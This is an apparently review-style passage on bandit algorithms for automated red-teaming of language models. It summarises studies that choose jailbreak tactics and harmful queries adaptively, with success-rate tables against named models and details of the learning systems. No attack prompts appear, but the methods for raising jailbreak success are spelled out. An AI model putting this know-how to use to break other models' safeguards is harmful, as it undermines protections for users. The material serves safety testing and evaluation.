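### When success rates are not stable

The basic forms of UCB and Thompson sampling assume that each tactic has a fixed success rate. This is reasonable if the queries arrive in random order and the target stays the same, but it fails if a tester works through the queries topic by topic or the developer patches the target during the test.

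Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues designed EXP3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) to work without any statistical assumptions about the payoffs (*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, 2002). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare this setting to a rigged casino, where the owner can set each slot machine's payout as he likes before every play.

EXP3 gives each tactic a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1. With K tactics, it picks tactic i with probability:

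pᵢ = (1 − γ) × wᵢ / Σwⱼ + γ / K

The system spreads a share γ of its attempts evenly over all tactics. After an attempt with result r (1 for success, 0 for failure), it multiplies the chosen tactic's weight by exp(γr / (K × pᵢ)).

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how rarely the system picks a tactic. If a tactic has a 2% chance of selection, a success counts 50 times as much as it would if the system picked that tactic every time. Without this correction, a good tactic with a low weight would stay low because the system seldom tried it. According to *Achieving Privacy in the Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2017), EXP3 keeps expected regret, measured against the best single tactic, within a multiple of √(T × K × ln K). However, EXP3 learns more slowly than Thompson sampling when the success rates are stable.

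### The rules compared on the same targets

*RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a system built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which teams attacked AI coding assistants using a limited number of conversations. The RedTWIZ team eventually had seven attack strategies and treated choosing among them as a bandit problem. To pick a selection rule for the contest's tournaments, the team tested four rules on three models. In each test, the system used every strategy equally often for 200 conversations, then followed the rule for another 200. The models date from 2024, so the success rates are of historical interest only.

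| Target | Equal turns | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 87.0 |

Learning more than doubled the success rate on Claude with UCB and Thompson sampling, but added only a few points on the other two models. When nearly every strategy works, as on Llama, there is little to gain from finding the best one. Most differences among the three learning rules are too small to mean much after 200 conversations. The clearest difference is on Claude, where epsilon-greedy scored 13.5 points below Thompson sampling.

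The rules differed more in how they spread their attempts. On Llama, epsilon-greedy used one strategy in 147 of the 200 conversations. That strategy had an 85% success rate, but three others scored between 89% and 93% in the test with equal turns, so epsilon-greedy may not have settled on the best one. Thompson sampling used the same strategy 121 times and never used two of the seven. UCB used no strategy more than 57 times, and the team chose it for the contest because it kept testing a wider range.

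The team also used a bandit to choose among ten categories of harmful request. Epsilon-greedy reached the highest success rate, 87.5%, while UCB explored too much and picked all ten categories almost equally often. With c = 2, the team's setting for strategies, UCB would give a category tried 20 times in 200 conversations a bonus of 1.03. Success rates can't differ by more than 1, so such a bonus would outweigh any difference between the categories and lead UCB to pick them about equally.

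### Red-Bandit: ten trained attack styles

*Red-Bandit*, by Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), combines a bandit with a trained attacker. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train ten add-ons for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Each add-on specialises in one broad style, such as role play, slang or hypothetical questions. It was rewarded whenever the safety classifier Llama Guard classified its prompt as unsafe, so this training didn't involve the target. During the test, a bandit picks one of the ten add-ons for each attempt and learns from how Llama Guard classifies the target's reply. The researchers tried both epsilon-greedy and UCB bandits.

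They tested Red-Bandit on 104 of the 520 harmful queries in AdvBench, a public list. They mainly compared it with Atoxia, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, using the figures from Atoxia's own paper. The table gives the percentage of queries on which at least one attempt succeeded. For Red-Bandit, it shows the better result from two bandit rules in each case, which gives it a slight advantage. All the targets date from 2024 or earlier.

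| Target | One attempt, Red-Bandit | One attempt, Atoxia | Ten attempts, Red-Bandit | Ten attempts, Atoxia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 | 73.1 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 71.2 | 82.7 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4 | 18.3 | 99.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6 | 61.4 | 98.1 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.2 | 55.6 | 94.2 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 48.2 | 93.3 | 82.4 |

Red-Bandit was behind on five of the six targets with one attempt per query, but ahead on all six with ten. One attempt on each of 104 queries leaves only about ten attempts per style, so the bandit has learned little by the end of the test. Ten attempts per query give it ten times as much evidence, but they also raise the success rate of any method that varies its prompts.

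These figures count an attempt as a success if the reply contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals, even if the reply was vague or useless. Ziakas and colleagues left out results judged by GPT-4o because, they say, it often passed harmful replies as safe. Their example doesn't support this very well, because GPT-4o's verdict of "safe" seems defensible. The query asks for a plan to steal a car, but the reply gives steps for defining the scope of an analysis, gathering data from official reports and analysing the data.

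Results on HarmBench, scored by the benchmark's own trained judge, are better evidence that the system works. With 20 attempts per query, the UCB version succeeded on 85% of queries against Llama 2 7B, while the best of the four older methods it was compared with reached 20%.

To measure how much the bandit itself contributed, which these totals don't show, Ziakas and colleagues removed the bandit and the training in separate tests and attacked Llama 3.1 8B with one attempt per query.

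| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither training nor bandit | 38.5 |
| Bandit only | 50.9 |
| Training only | 55.8 |
| Both | 58.7 |

The bandit added 12.4 points to an untrained attacker but only 2.9 points to a trained one. On 104 queries, 2.9 points is three queries, which could easily be chance. Perhaps the training made all ten styles good enough that the choice between them mattered less.

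Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a target, since the style it picks most often should be the one the target is most vulnerable to. But their two bandit rules most often picked different styles on three of the four targets for which they report the choices. On GPT-4o, UCB picked historical scenarios most often, in 24% of attempts, while epsilon-greedy picked slang most often, in 46%. A bandit can concentrate on whichever good option it finds early, so a tester who wants a diagnosis should probably try each style equally often.

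### Seventy known tactics on fifteen models

In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested bandits on a much larger scale, with existing tactics instead of newly trained ones. They ran 70 published jailbreaks against 15 open-weight models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. They trained the bandits on 9,036 harmful queries and tested them on a separate 1,239. Another language model judged each reply. They gave it the plain harmful query instead of the disguised version, so that a disguise that fooled the target would be less likely to fool the judge.

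Testing every tactic on every learning query would take 70 × 9,036 = 632,520 attempts per model. A bandit makes one attempt per query, or 9,036 in total. (The researchers did run all the combinations, which let them compare the bandits with an algorithm that sees every result.)

In the main test, the bandits stopped learning after the 9,036 queries and used what they had learned to choose one tactic for each query in the test set. Averaged over the 15 models, the success rate was about 37 percentage points higher with Thompson sampling than with tactics picked uniformly at random, and about 27 points higher with EXP3.

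Part of the gain came from finding tactics that suit a particular model. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the tactic with the best average across all models succeeded only 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 49%. In another test, Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 tactics with the best averages and kept the 10 worst. Thompson sampling, EXP3 and one other bandit still succeeded at least half the time, compared with about 20% for uniform choice, so a tactic that does poorly on most models can apparently work well on one.

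A simpler method can match the saving over exhaustive testing, which makes that saving less impressive. A tester could try all 70 tactics on a random sample of 129 queries, which also takes about 9,000 attempts, and keep the tactic that succeeds most often. Shukla and colleagues object that this method can fail if the queries come in a misleading order. They searched for such an order for Llama 3.1 70B and found one in which the first 129 queries favoured a tactic that then succeeded on only 5.1% of the test set, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. But if the tester shuffles the queries first, 129 results are enough to estimate a tactic's success rate to within about nine percentage points, so the method would probably find one of the best tactics. Thompson sampling's more certain advantage is that it succeeds more often while it is still learning, because it stops trying tactics that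 fail.

### What carries over to other topics and models

The queries cover six areas: finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and harm to the public. To test whether what the bandits learned applies to new areas, Shukla and colleagues trained them on five areas and tested them on the sixth. Each algorithm's average success rate stayed within about six points of its result in the main test. Thompson sampling scored between 82% and 88% on every area left out of its training. The best tactic therefore seems to depend much more on the target than on the topic.

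What EXP3 learned on one model also helped it attack others, especially those in the same family. When it learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and attacked the 27-billion version, it succeeded 87% of the time, only two percentage points less than when it learned on the larger model itself. After learning on the 4-billion version, it still reached 82%. In a small trial against Grok, a commercial system, attacks using weights learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 21% of the time, and the results varied with the settings and even the time of day.

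Without the learning phase, the bandits' success rates on the 1,239 test queries dropped sharply. Dividing that many attempts evenly among 70 tactics gives each about 18, which is too few to distinguish a good tactic from a lucky one. An algorithm that saw the results of all 70 tactics on each query kept nearly its full success rate, so the drop came from having too few results.

### Why ignoring the query worked better

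The rules described so far ignore the query and learn one ranking of tactics for everything. A contextual bandit instead predicts how well each tactic will work on the query at hand. It should have an advantage if different queries call for different tactics, but Shukla and colleagues found the opposite. These are the average success rates when the bandits were tested on an area they had not seen:

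| Algorithm | Uses the query? | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | No | 84.6 |
| EXP3 | No | 73.0 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 69.7 |
| SquareCB | Yes | 54.1 |
| LinearCB | Yes | 47.2 |

The unfamiliar topics can't be the main reason, since the averages were similar in the main test. A single ranking also couldn't improve much on Thompson sampling. An algorithm that was given the results of all 70 tactics on every learning query, but like Thompson sampling ignored the query's content, averaged 86.2%.

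One possible explanation is that the query contains nothing useful for choosing a tactic, because the same tactic is best for nearly all queries. The similar results across topics support this. But when Shukla and colleagues allowed five different tactics per query, the average success rate rose to as much as 97%, so another tactic worked for most of the queries on which the favourite failed. A good enough predictor might be able to tell which tactic will work, although nobody knows how much of this difference can be predicted from the query's text.

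Shukla and colleagues write that the cause is not entirely clear, but they suspect an interplay between the features that describe each prompt and the models that make predictions from them. The features look weak. A language model turned each finished prompt, with the tactic applied, into an embedding of several hundred numbers, which the researchers compressed to between 10 and 32. Many tactics add a long text to a short query, so the compressed features may describe the tactic well but hardly describe the query at all. All three contextual algorithms also assume that success depends linearly on the features.

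The contextual algorithms also have to estimate more from the same data. With 9,036 attempts and 70 tactics, each tactic gets about 129 results on average, which is plenty for estimating one success rate. But LinUCB fits ten numbers for each tactic, using only that tactic's results.

For SquareCB there is a more specific explanation in the formula. SquareCB predicts each tactic's chance of failure and makes the one with the lowest prediction its favourite. It picks every other tactic i with probability:

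pᵢ = 1 / (K + λ × (ŷᵢ − ŷ_best))

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted chance of failure, and the favourite gets the remaining probability. K is 70, and with the settings Shukla and colleagues report, λ is about 58. Even if the system predicted a 100% chance of success for its favourite and a 100% chance of failure for the 69 others, each of the others would still get a probability of 1 in 128, and together they would take 54% of the attempts. This exploration continues during the test, when it no longer helps because the system has stopped learning.

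A rough calculation suggests that exploration could account for most of SquareCB's shortfall, even if its predictions were good. Suppose its favourite tactic succeeds 86% of the time and the others average 47%, roughly as the results for the best single ranking and for uniform choice imply. SquareCB would then give about three-quarters of its attempts to the other tactics and succeed about 57% of the time, close to the 54% in the table.

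LinUCB has a milder form of the same problem. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction, and the bonus stops shrinking once learning stops, so LinUCB can keep choosing a rarely tried tactic however often it fails. When Shukla and colleagues let the algorithms keep learning during the test, LinUCB gained about six points. LinearCB did no better than uniform choice even though its formula makes it explore less than SquareCB, so the cause must have been poor predictions rather than too much exploration.

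The experiment is therefore good evidence for starting with a simple bandit, especially if the tester can make only a few thousand attempts. It is much weaker evidence that the query doesn't matter, because the contextual algorithms used coarse features and linear predictions, and at least one of them explored far too much. Zymet and colleagues use a more flexible method, neural Thompson sampling, in which a neural network makes the predictions.

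## Learning which query to pair with which tactic

Predicting a separate success rate for each query helps only if different queries call for different tactics. There is a pairing effect when a tactic's success, compared with that of other tactics, depends on the query. Suppose a tester has two harmful queries and two tactics, with these success rates:

| | Query A | Query B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
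| Tactic 1 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Tactic 2 | 10% | 60% | 35% |

If both queries come up equally often, a system that records results only by tactic will measure a 35% success rate for each one. More testing won't help, because the averages are equal, and the system's expected success rate will stay at 35%, the same as choosing at random. A system that records results for each pair of query and tactic will learn to use tactic 1 on query A and tactic 2 on query B, and its success rate will approach 60%.

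A difference in query difficulty can look like a pairing effect. If both tactics succeed 60% of the time on query A and 10% on query B, then A is an easier query. A system that chooses the query as well as the tactic can still reach 60% by always choosing A.

Zymet and colleagues presented Adaptive Instruction Composition, a system from Capital One, in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The system chooses both the query and the tactic, so a rise in its success rate could come from easier queries, tactics that work better on every query, or better pairing.

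### How common pairing effects are

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful queries to eight open-weight models, first as plain requests and then rewritten with eleven known attacks. The attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies about violent crimes from 1.6% to 16.7%, but lowered the rate for sexual content from 20.3% to 17.7%. An attack's effect therefore depends on the topic, partly because the unsafe rate has more room to rise when the models refuse nearly all the plain requests.

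But there is less evidence on how to choose between tactics, which a red-teaming system has to do. Under attack, the eleven topics differed by only eight percentage points, while the averages for different kinds of attack ranged from 12% to 36%. Maple and colleagues don't give the rate for each attack on each topic, which would show whether the best attack varies by topic. Their judge also wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies in a check against human labels, so differences of a few points mean little.

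*JailbreakRadar* (2024) does have this breakdown, for six attack families and 16 request categories, though the eight models it tested are now out of date. Three families worked fairly well in every category, and most obfuscation attacks worked poorly in nearly all of them. This suggests that pairing effects between broad families and broad topics are modest. Again, the attacks helped most where plain requests usually failed. Success rose from 6% to 38% for hate and harassment, but fell from 86% to 67% for political activities.

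A system that considers only such broad topics can miss differences between queries. Shukla and colleagues labelled each query complex if writing it takes technical expertise and simple if not. On average over their 70 tactics, complex queries succeeded about 9 percentage points more often than simple ones, but the difference was as large as 26 points with some tactics.

Testers can look for pairing effects in a grid of success rates. The tool in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) charts the success rate for each combination of harm category and attack type, using colour to show the values. A grid of 15 categories and 10 types has 150 cells, so 10,000 attempts would put about 67 in each, enough to reveal large differences. A plain bandit could treat each cell as an option. But a grid with a row for every query and a column for every tactic in the WildTeaming lists would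 have 672 million cells, and nearly all would stay empty.

### How Adaptive Instruction Composition makes its choice

To get around this problem, Zymet and colleagues predict the success of a combination from the meanings of its query and tactic. Each attempt works as follows.

1. It draws 500 candidates at random from the lists. In the basic version, a candidate is one query with one tactic.
2. It represents each query and each tactic by an embedding of 10 numbers and joins the two, so that 20 numbers describe the candidate.
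3. A small neural network uses these numbers to predict how likely the candidate is to succeed. A separate formula estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
4. The system draws a random score for each candidate from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The prediction sets the centre of the curve, and the uncertainty sets its width.
5. The candidate with the highest score becomes the instruction for the attacker model, and the attempt runs in the usual way, ending with a verdict of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
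6. The system uses this verdict to adjust the network and the uncertainty estimates.
7. If the attempt succeeded, the system adds that exact combination to a blocklist and never uses it again.

The network starts with random weights and learns only from the attempts in the run, of which there are normally 10,000.

### Turning texts into numbers

The sentence-embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 first turns each query and each tactic into 768 numbers. The program UMAP then reduces these to 10 numbers in a way meant to keep neighbouring texts close together.

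Developers trained the embedding model contrastively, adjusting it to place sentences with similar meanings close together and unrelated ones far apart. BERT, an older Google language model, learned mainly by filling in missing words, and its embeddings reflect similarity of meaning less well.

Zymet and colleagues ran their system against Mistral 7B with three kinds of embedding. One came from the contrastively trained model, and the other two came from plain BERT, which can represent a sentence by a single summary position or by an average over all its words. The system learned faster and reached a higher success rate with the contrastive embeddings than with either BERT version.

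A likely reason is that texts with similar meanings tend to succeed or fail together, so if their embeddings are close, one result improves the predictions for all of them. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of contrastive training, because all-mpnet-base-v2 also builds on a newer base model than BERT.

The system also learned faster with embeddings of 10 numbers per text than with 50, probably because the larger input requires a network with 10,201 weights instead of 2,201, while the number of results to learn from stays the same.

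### How the network can represent a pairing effect

The network has two layers. The first, called the hidden layer, has 100 units. Each unit multiplies the 20 inputs by its own weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero if it isn't. The second layer adds up the 100 outputs, again with weights and a constant, to give the prediction. The total number of weights, including the constants, is:

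(20 + 1) × 100 + (100 + 1) = 2,201

Without the hidden layer, the prediction would be one number for the query plus another for the tactic, so the model couldn't represent a pairing effect. In the two-by-two example, its predictions for the two good pairs would have to add up to the same total as those for the two bad pairs, but the true totals are 120% and 20%. The best it could do is predict 35% for all four pairs.

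Two hidden units are enough to get the example right. Let *q* be 1 for query A and −1 for query B, and let *t* be 1 for tactic 1 and −1 for tactic 2. Then:

success rate = 0.10 + 0.25 × [max(0, q + t) + max(0, −q − t)]

For query A with tactic 1, q + t is 2, so the formula gives 0.10 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.60. It also gives 0.60 for query B with tactic 2. For the two bad pairs, q + t is 0, so the result is 0.10.

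The network can also make predictions for combinations that the system has never tried. It uses the same 2,201 weights for all 672 million combinations, so each result changes the predictions for many of them, with the largest changes generally for combinations whose embeddings are similar to the one tried. If one fictional framing has worked on several queries about forged documents, the network will probably predict more success for other fictional framings and other queries about forgery.

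Spreading 10,000 attempts over 13,311 tactics gives less than one result per tactic on average, so a system needs such generalisation even to learn about tactics alone.

Shukla and colleagues gave their contextual bandits an embedding of the whole finished prompt. Zymet and colleagues instead represented the query and the tactic with 10 numbers each, so a long tactic can't outweigh a short query. This difference may help explain why information about the query seemed useless in one project and useful in the other. Neither group tried the other's method, so the comparison is indirect.

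### Estimating the uncertainty

Thompson sampling needs to know how uncertain each prediction is. With a few tactics, the system can count how often it has tried each one, but here nearly every combination of query and tactic is untried. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates uncertainty from the network itself. Uncertainty is high when a prediction depends on weights that hardly mattered for earlier choices, and it falls as more choices depend on those weights.

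In the version that Zymet and colleagues use, the mean μ and variance σ² for a candidate x are:

μ(x) = f(x; θ)

σ²(x) = λ × g(x)ᵀ U⁻¹ g(x)

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for the candidate's 20 numbers, given the network's current weights θ. The gradient g(x) is a list of 2,201 numbers, one for each weight, that measure how much the output would change if that weight changed slightly. U is the uncertainty matrix, which summarises the gradients of all the candidates tried so far, and λ is a setting that controls exploration. The random score comes from a normal distribution with this mean and variance.

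U starts with λ on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. After each choice, the system updates it using the gradient of the chosen candidate x\*:

U_new = U_old + g(x\*) g(x\*)ᵀ

The full matrix would have nearly five million entries, and the variance formula needs its inverse, which takes a lot of computation. Like Zhang and colleagues in their experiments, Zymet and colleagues keep only the diagonal. The variance then becomes a simple sum over the weights:

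σ²(x) = Σ gⱼ² / (1 + Sⱼ / λ)

Sⱼ is the sum of the squared gradients for weight *j* over all earlier choices. As Sⱼ grows, weight *j* contributes less to the variance.

Suppose one candidate has a predicted success rate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a predicted success rate of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The second gets the higher score about 31% of the time. If attempts with similar combinations reduce its standard deviation to 0.05 without changing its prediction, it gets the higher score only 8% of the time.

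After each verdict, the system adjusts the weights by one small step that reduces the following quantity:

L(θ) = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − rᵢ)² + (λ / t) × ½ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the verdicts rᵢ on all *t* attempts so far. The second is a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values θ₀, which prevents the network from overfitting to the first few results. Because the system divides the penalty by *t*, it soon becomes negligible.

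Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when results arrive in batches instead of one at a time. Their method lost less performance than a similar one based on UCB, perhaps because random scores keep the choices within a batch varied. This would help a tester who wants to run many attempts in parallel.

### The subtle and aggressive settings

Zymet and colleagues compare a "subtle" version of their system, which explores more, with an "aggressive" one, which concentrates sooner on what has worked. The versions differ only in λ, which is 1 for the subtle version. The aggressive version uses 0.1 against Mistral 7B and 0.01 against two Llama 3 models.

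The paper describes λ as determining the initial uncertainty, but its formulas imply something else. Before the first attempt, every Sⱼ is zero, so the variance is the same whatever λ is. What λ controls is how fast the uncertainty shrinks. This is easiest to see in a network with just one weight, whose gradient is always 1. After *n* attempts, the standard deviation of the score is √(λ / (λ + n)):

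| Attempts so far | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

One attempt with λ = 0.01 reduces the uncertainty as much as 100 attempts with λ = 1. A real network has many weights and its gradients vary, so its uncertainty shrinks less evenly, but λ has a similar effect.

Even moderate uncertainty can strongly affect which of 500 candidates is chosen. If they all had the same prediction and standard deviation, the highest score would typically be about three standard deviations above the prediction. With a standard deviation of 0.3, that difference is 0.9, almost the whole range between certain failure and certain success, so the choice would be close to random. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it is only 0.09, so a candidate with a clearly better prediction would usually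 be chosen.

The method has a second control, ν, which multiplies the standard deviation directly. Zymet and colleagues leave it at 1 because they found it has much the same effect as λ. Against Mistral 7B, lowering λ to 0.01 gave a success rate of about 78% by the end of the run, and lowering ν to 0.1 instead gave about 75%. The effects are similar because, after many attempts, either change makes the variance about 100 times smaller.

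Replacing Thompson sampling with a UCB rule also gave about 75%, so the exploration rule seems to matter less than the amount of exploration. The researchers chose λ = 0.1 for their main experiment on Mistral 7B because 0.01 made the system repeat queries too often.

### Why the system scores only 500 candidates

The system scores 500 random candidates before each attempt, which takes 5 million predictions over 10,000 attempts. Scoring all 672 million one-tactic combinations each time would take 6.7 trillion. Sampling probably loses little, since 500 random candidates have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of the best 1% of all combinations, though only a 39% chance of including one of the best 0.1%. The success rate did not improve when Zymet and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 1,000 or 1,500, perhaps because the network's predictions aren't precise enough to distinguish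 an excellent candidate from a very good one.

Drawing candidates at random also helps keep the tests varied. Each query appears only about 99 times among the 5 million candidates, so the system can't use it much more often than that, even if it is the easiest query.

The blocklist has much less effect because the random draw already prevents nearly all exact repeats. If 5,000 attempts spread over the run succeeded, only about 19 of the 5 million candidates would repeat a successful combination. Zymet and colleagues say the blocklist forces the system to apply what it has learned to related combinations instead of repeating successful ones, but it doesn't stop the system from using the same query with a slightly different tactic.

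The judge's verdict is the only reward, and a success counts the same whether it is new or resembles a hundred earlier ones. The variety comes from the random scores and the random candidates, although the researchers also write that the system learns to optimise effectiveness and diversity together. The aggressive version has less randomness in its scores, so its attacks will probably be more alike.

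### What the theory guarantees

Zhang and colleagues proved that the regret of neural Thompson sampling grows roughly as the square root of the number of attempts, multiplied by a measure of how complex the data are. But the proof requires a far wider network than anyone could build. The required width grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the number of attempts times the sixth power of the number of candidates. For 10,000 attempts and 500 candidates, that product is more than 10⁴⁰, while the network at Capital One has 100 hidden units. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also used 100 units in their own experiments.

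The proof needs such width because it relies on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of a network. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains that this kernel corresponds to a network of infinite width.

The guarantee can be uninformative even for a network that wide. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that the limit on regret can grow in proportion to the number of attempts, and a system that never learns also stays within such a limit. The guarantee also compares the system's choice only with the best of the candidates on offer, so in red teaming it would cover the 500 drawn for each attempt, not the whole list.

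The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Zhang and colleagues turned six standard classification datasets, none of which involved language models, into bandit problems. The algorithm had to pick the right class and learned only whether its choice was correct. Neural Thompson sampling was among the best methods on all six datasets, and methods that assumed a linear relationship tended to do worse.

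### What the design cannot do

Zymet and colleagues didn't measure how much of their system's advantage comes from pairing particular queries with particular tactics. Removing the hidden layer would be one way to find out, since the remaining 21 weights would score the query and the tactic separately. They tried adding a second hidden layer, which didn't help, but they don't report removing the first. Much of the gain may come from choosing easier queries, since the aggressive version narrowed its choice of queries as it learned but hardly narrowed its choice of tactics.

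The test on HarmBench comes closer to isolating the choice of tactic, because the query is fixed and the system picks only the tactic. But the test didn't compare the system with picking tactics at random, so it's unclear there too how much learning contributes.

The network also can't distinguish two texts with the same embedding. If two tactics have the same 10 numbers, it must give them the same prediction, even if one always works and the other never does. Tactics with similar embeddings cause a milder version of this problem. Translating a query into French and translating it into a language with little training text are similar ideas, so their embeddings are probably close, but a model may refuse the first and answer the second. A plain bandit with a separate record for each tactic would find the difference if it could try each one often enough.

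The judge's errors can also skew what the system learns. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 may count some harmless replies as failures of the target. The learning layer treats these errors as real successes. If they are common on one topic, the system will keep returning to that topic, and its measured success rate will rise even though it has found no new weaknesses.

Finally, the system can't add new tactics to its list, even if the attacker model happens to find an approach that works much better than the instruction it was given. The learning layer records only the combination and the verdict, so it can't identify what was new in the prompt or pass it on to the attacker for the next attempt. The blocklist then rules out that combination.

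## What adaptive pairing gained over random pairing

Zymet and colleagues measured what their learning layer adds by comparing their system with one that draws queries and tactics at random, as WildTeaming does. Both used the same lists, instruction template, attacker model and judge (Llama Guard 2). Each made 10,000 attempts on each of three open-weight targets, combining one query with one tactic per attempt. The learning system ran twice on each target, once with the subtle, more exploratory setting and once with the aggressive one.

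In the table, "distinct queries" is the number of different queries that succeeded at least once. "Similarity" is how close the embeddings of the successful prompts are on average, so a higher figure means less variety. The targets date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the differences between the systems are still informative.

| Target | Choice of combination | ASR (%) | Successes | Distinct queries | Similarity |
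|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Random | 25.2 | 2,521 | 2,408 | 0.271 |
| | Subtle | 36.3 | 3,626 | 3,021 | 0.270 |
| | Aggressive | 56.7 | 5,673 | 2,613 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3 70B | Random | 8.8 | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| | Subtle | 15.5 | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| | Aggressive | 45.0 | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Random | 18.3 | 1,830 | 1,763 | 0.266 |
| | Subtle | 24.7 | 2,465 | 2,240 | 0.269 |
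| | Aggressive | 55.8 | 5,579 | 1,900 | 0.353 |

Across the three targets, the aggressive setting multiplied the success rate of random combination by between 2.3 and 5.1, and the subtle setting by between 1.3 and 1.8. Help Net Security's report that the adaptive system "more than doubled" the rate on all three targets is therefore true only of the aggressive setting. The same article credits the system with a wider range of successful queries, but most of that advantage belongs to the subtle setting, so no single run produced both results in full.

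### More successes, but not many more queries

The trade-off is sharpest on Llama 3 70B. The aggressive setting had 5.1 times as many successes as random choice but only 1.2 times as many distinct queries. It gained 3,624 successes and 188 distinct queries over random choice, or about one query for every 19 successes. The subtle setting gained 676 successes and 457 distinct queries, or about two queries for every three successes.

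The aggressive setting covered more distinct queries than random choice in the same number of attempts. But on Llama 3 70B, its first 900 successes covered at most 704 distinct queries, while random choice covered 864 in 876 successes. Random choice therefore gives reviewers more variety for their time if they have to read every success before it goes into a report or a training set.

On Mistral, the search kept narrowing throughout the run under the aggressive setting. The average similarity between successful queries rose from 0.147 over the first 500 successes to 0.332 over the last few hundred, while under the subtle setting it stayed between 0.148 and 0.159. The whole-run average therefore understates how narrow the aggressive search had become by the end, and a longer run might have narrowed it further. On Llama 3 70B, most of the narrowing happened early, and similarity levelled off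 at around 0.26.

### Three tactics per instruction

Zymet and colleagues also ran both systems with three tactics per instruction, on Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B. The random system did about as well as before, with 2,503 successes on Mistral and 1,771 on Llama, so extra tactics don't seem to make an attack stronger on average.

Using several tactics instead of one changed what the aggressive learner found. On Llama 3.3 70B, its successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but its distinct queries rose from 1,900 to 2,725. On Mistral, it had nearly as many successes as with one tactic (5,414) and 40% more distinct queries (3,663). On both targets, it had more successes and more distinct queries than the subtle one-tactic setting, although its successful queries were somewhat more alike. A tester who wants both might therefore do better with several tactics and little exploration than with one tactic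 and a lot of exploration.

The researchers suggest that adding tactics is a way to control diversity, perhaps a better one than adding randomness to the scores. They call the loss of success "slight", but on Llama 3.3 70B it was a third. The extra diversity may instead come from slower learning. With three tactics, the network has 40 inputs instead of 20 and nearly twice as many weights, so it probably learns more slowly and has narrowed its search less after 10,000 attempts. A longer run with three tactics would help decide between the two explanations, because a network that learns slowly should eventually narrow its search as much as one that learns fast.

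### Transfer to another target

A learning layer would need less training overall if what it learned on one model also worked on others. To test whether it does, Zymet and colleagues trained the system on one target for 10,000 attempts, then let it choose combinations for another target for 5,000 attempts without further learning. The table gives the success rates on the second target, alongside the rate for random choice from the main experiment.

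| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 8.8 | 18.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | 25.2 | 31.2 | 55.5 |

The transferred system beat random choice in all four cases. The aggressive system trained on Llama scored 55.5% on Mistral, which is 98% of the 56.7% it scored when trained on Mistral.

That comparison favours transfer, because the 56.7% includes early attempts, when the system had learned almost nothing, while the transferred system was already fully trained. A system that learned on Mistral with the λ of the aggressive Llama runs ended its run at about 78%, and the transferred system kept about 71% of that performance. The same effect probably explains why the subtle setting did better on Llama 3 70B after learning on Mistral (18.4%) than while learning on Llama itself (15.5%).

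Transfer could be most useful on a well-defended target, where successes are too rare to learn from. The researchers suggest training on an easier model first, and the aggressive system trained on Mistral succeeded 2.9 times as often on Llama as random choice. Its success rate was still well below the 45.0% the system averaged when trained directly on Llama.

### Easier queries or better pairs

Choosing easier queries could by itself produce a gain as large as the aggressive setting's. Suppose 2% of the queries succeed 45% of the time on Llama 3 70B, whatever the tactic. About ten of 500 random candidates would then contain such a query. A system that learned to recognise these queries and ignored the tactics would match the aggressive setting's 45.0%.

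The counts of distinct queries and tactics suggest that something like this happened. If the 4,500 successes on Llama 3 70B had been spread evenly over the lists, they would have involved about 4,300 queries and 3,800 tactics. The table compares the actual counts with an even spread for each target.

| Target, aggressive setting | Distinct queries, % of even spread | Distinct tactics, % of even spread |
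|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 75 |

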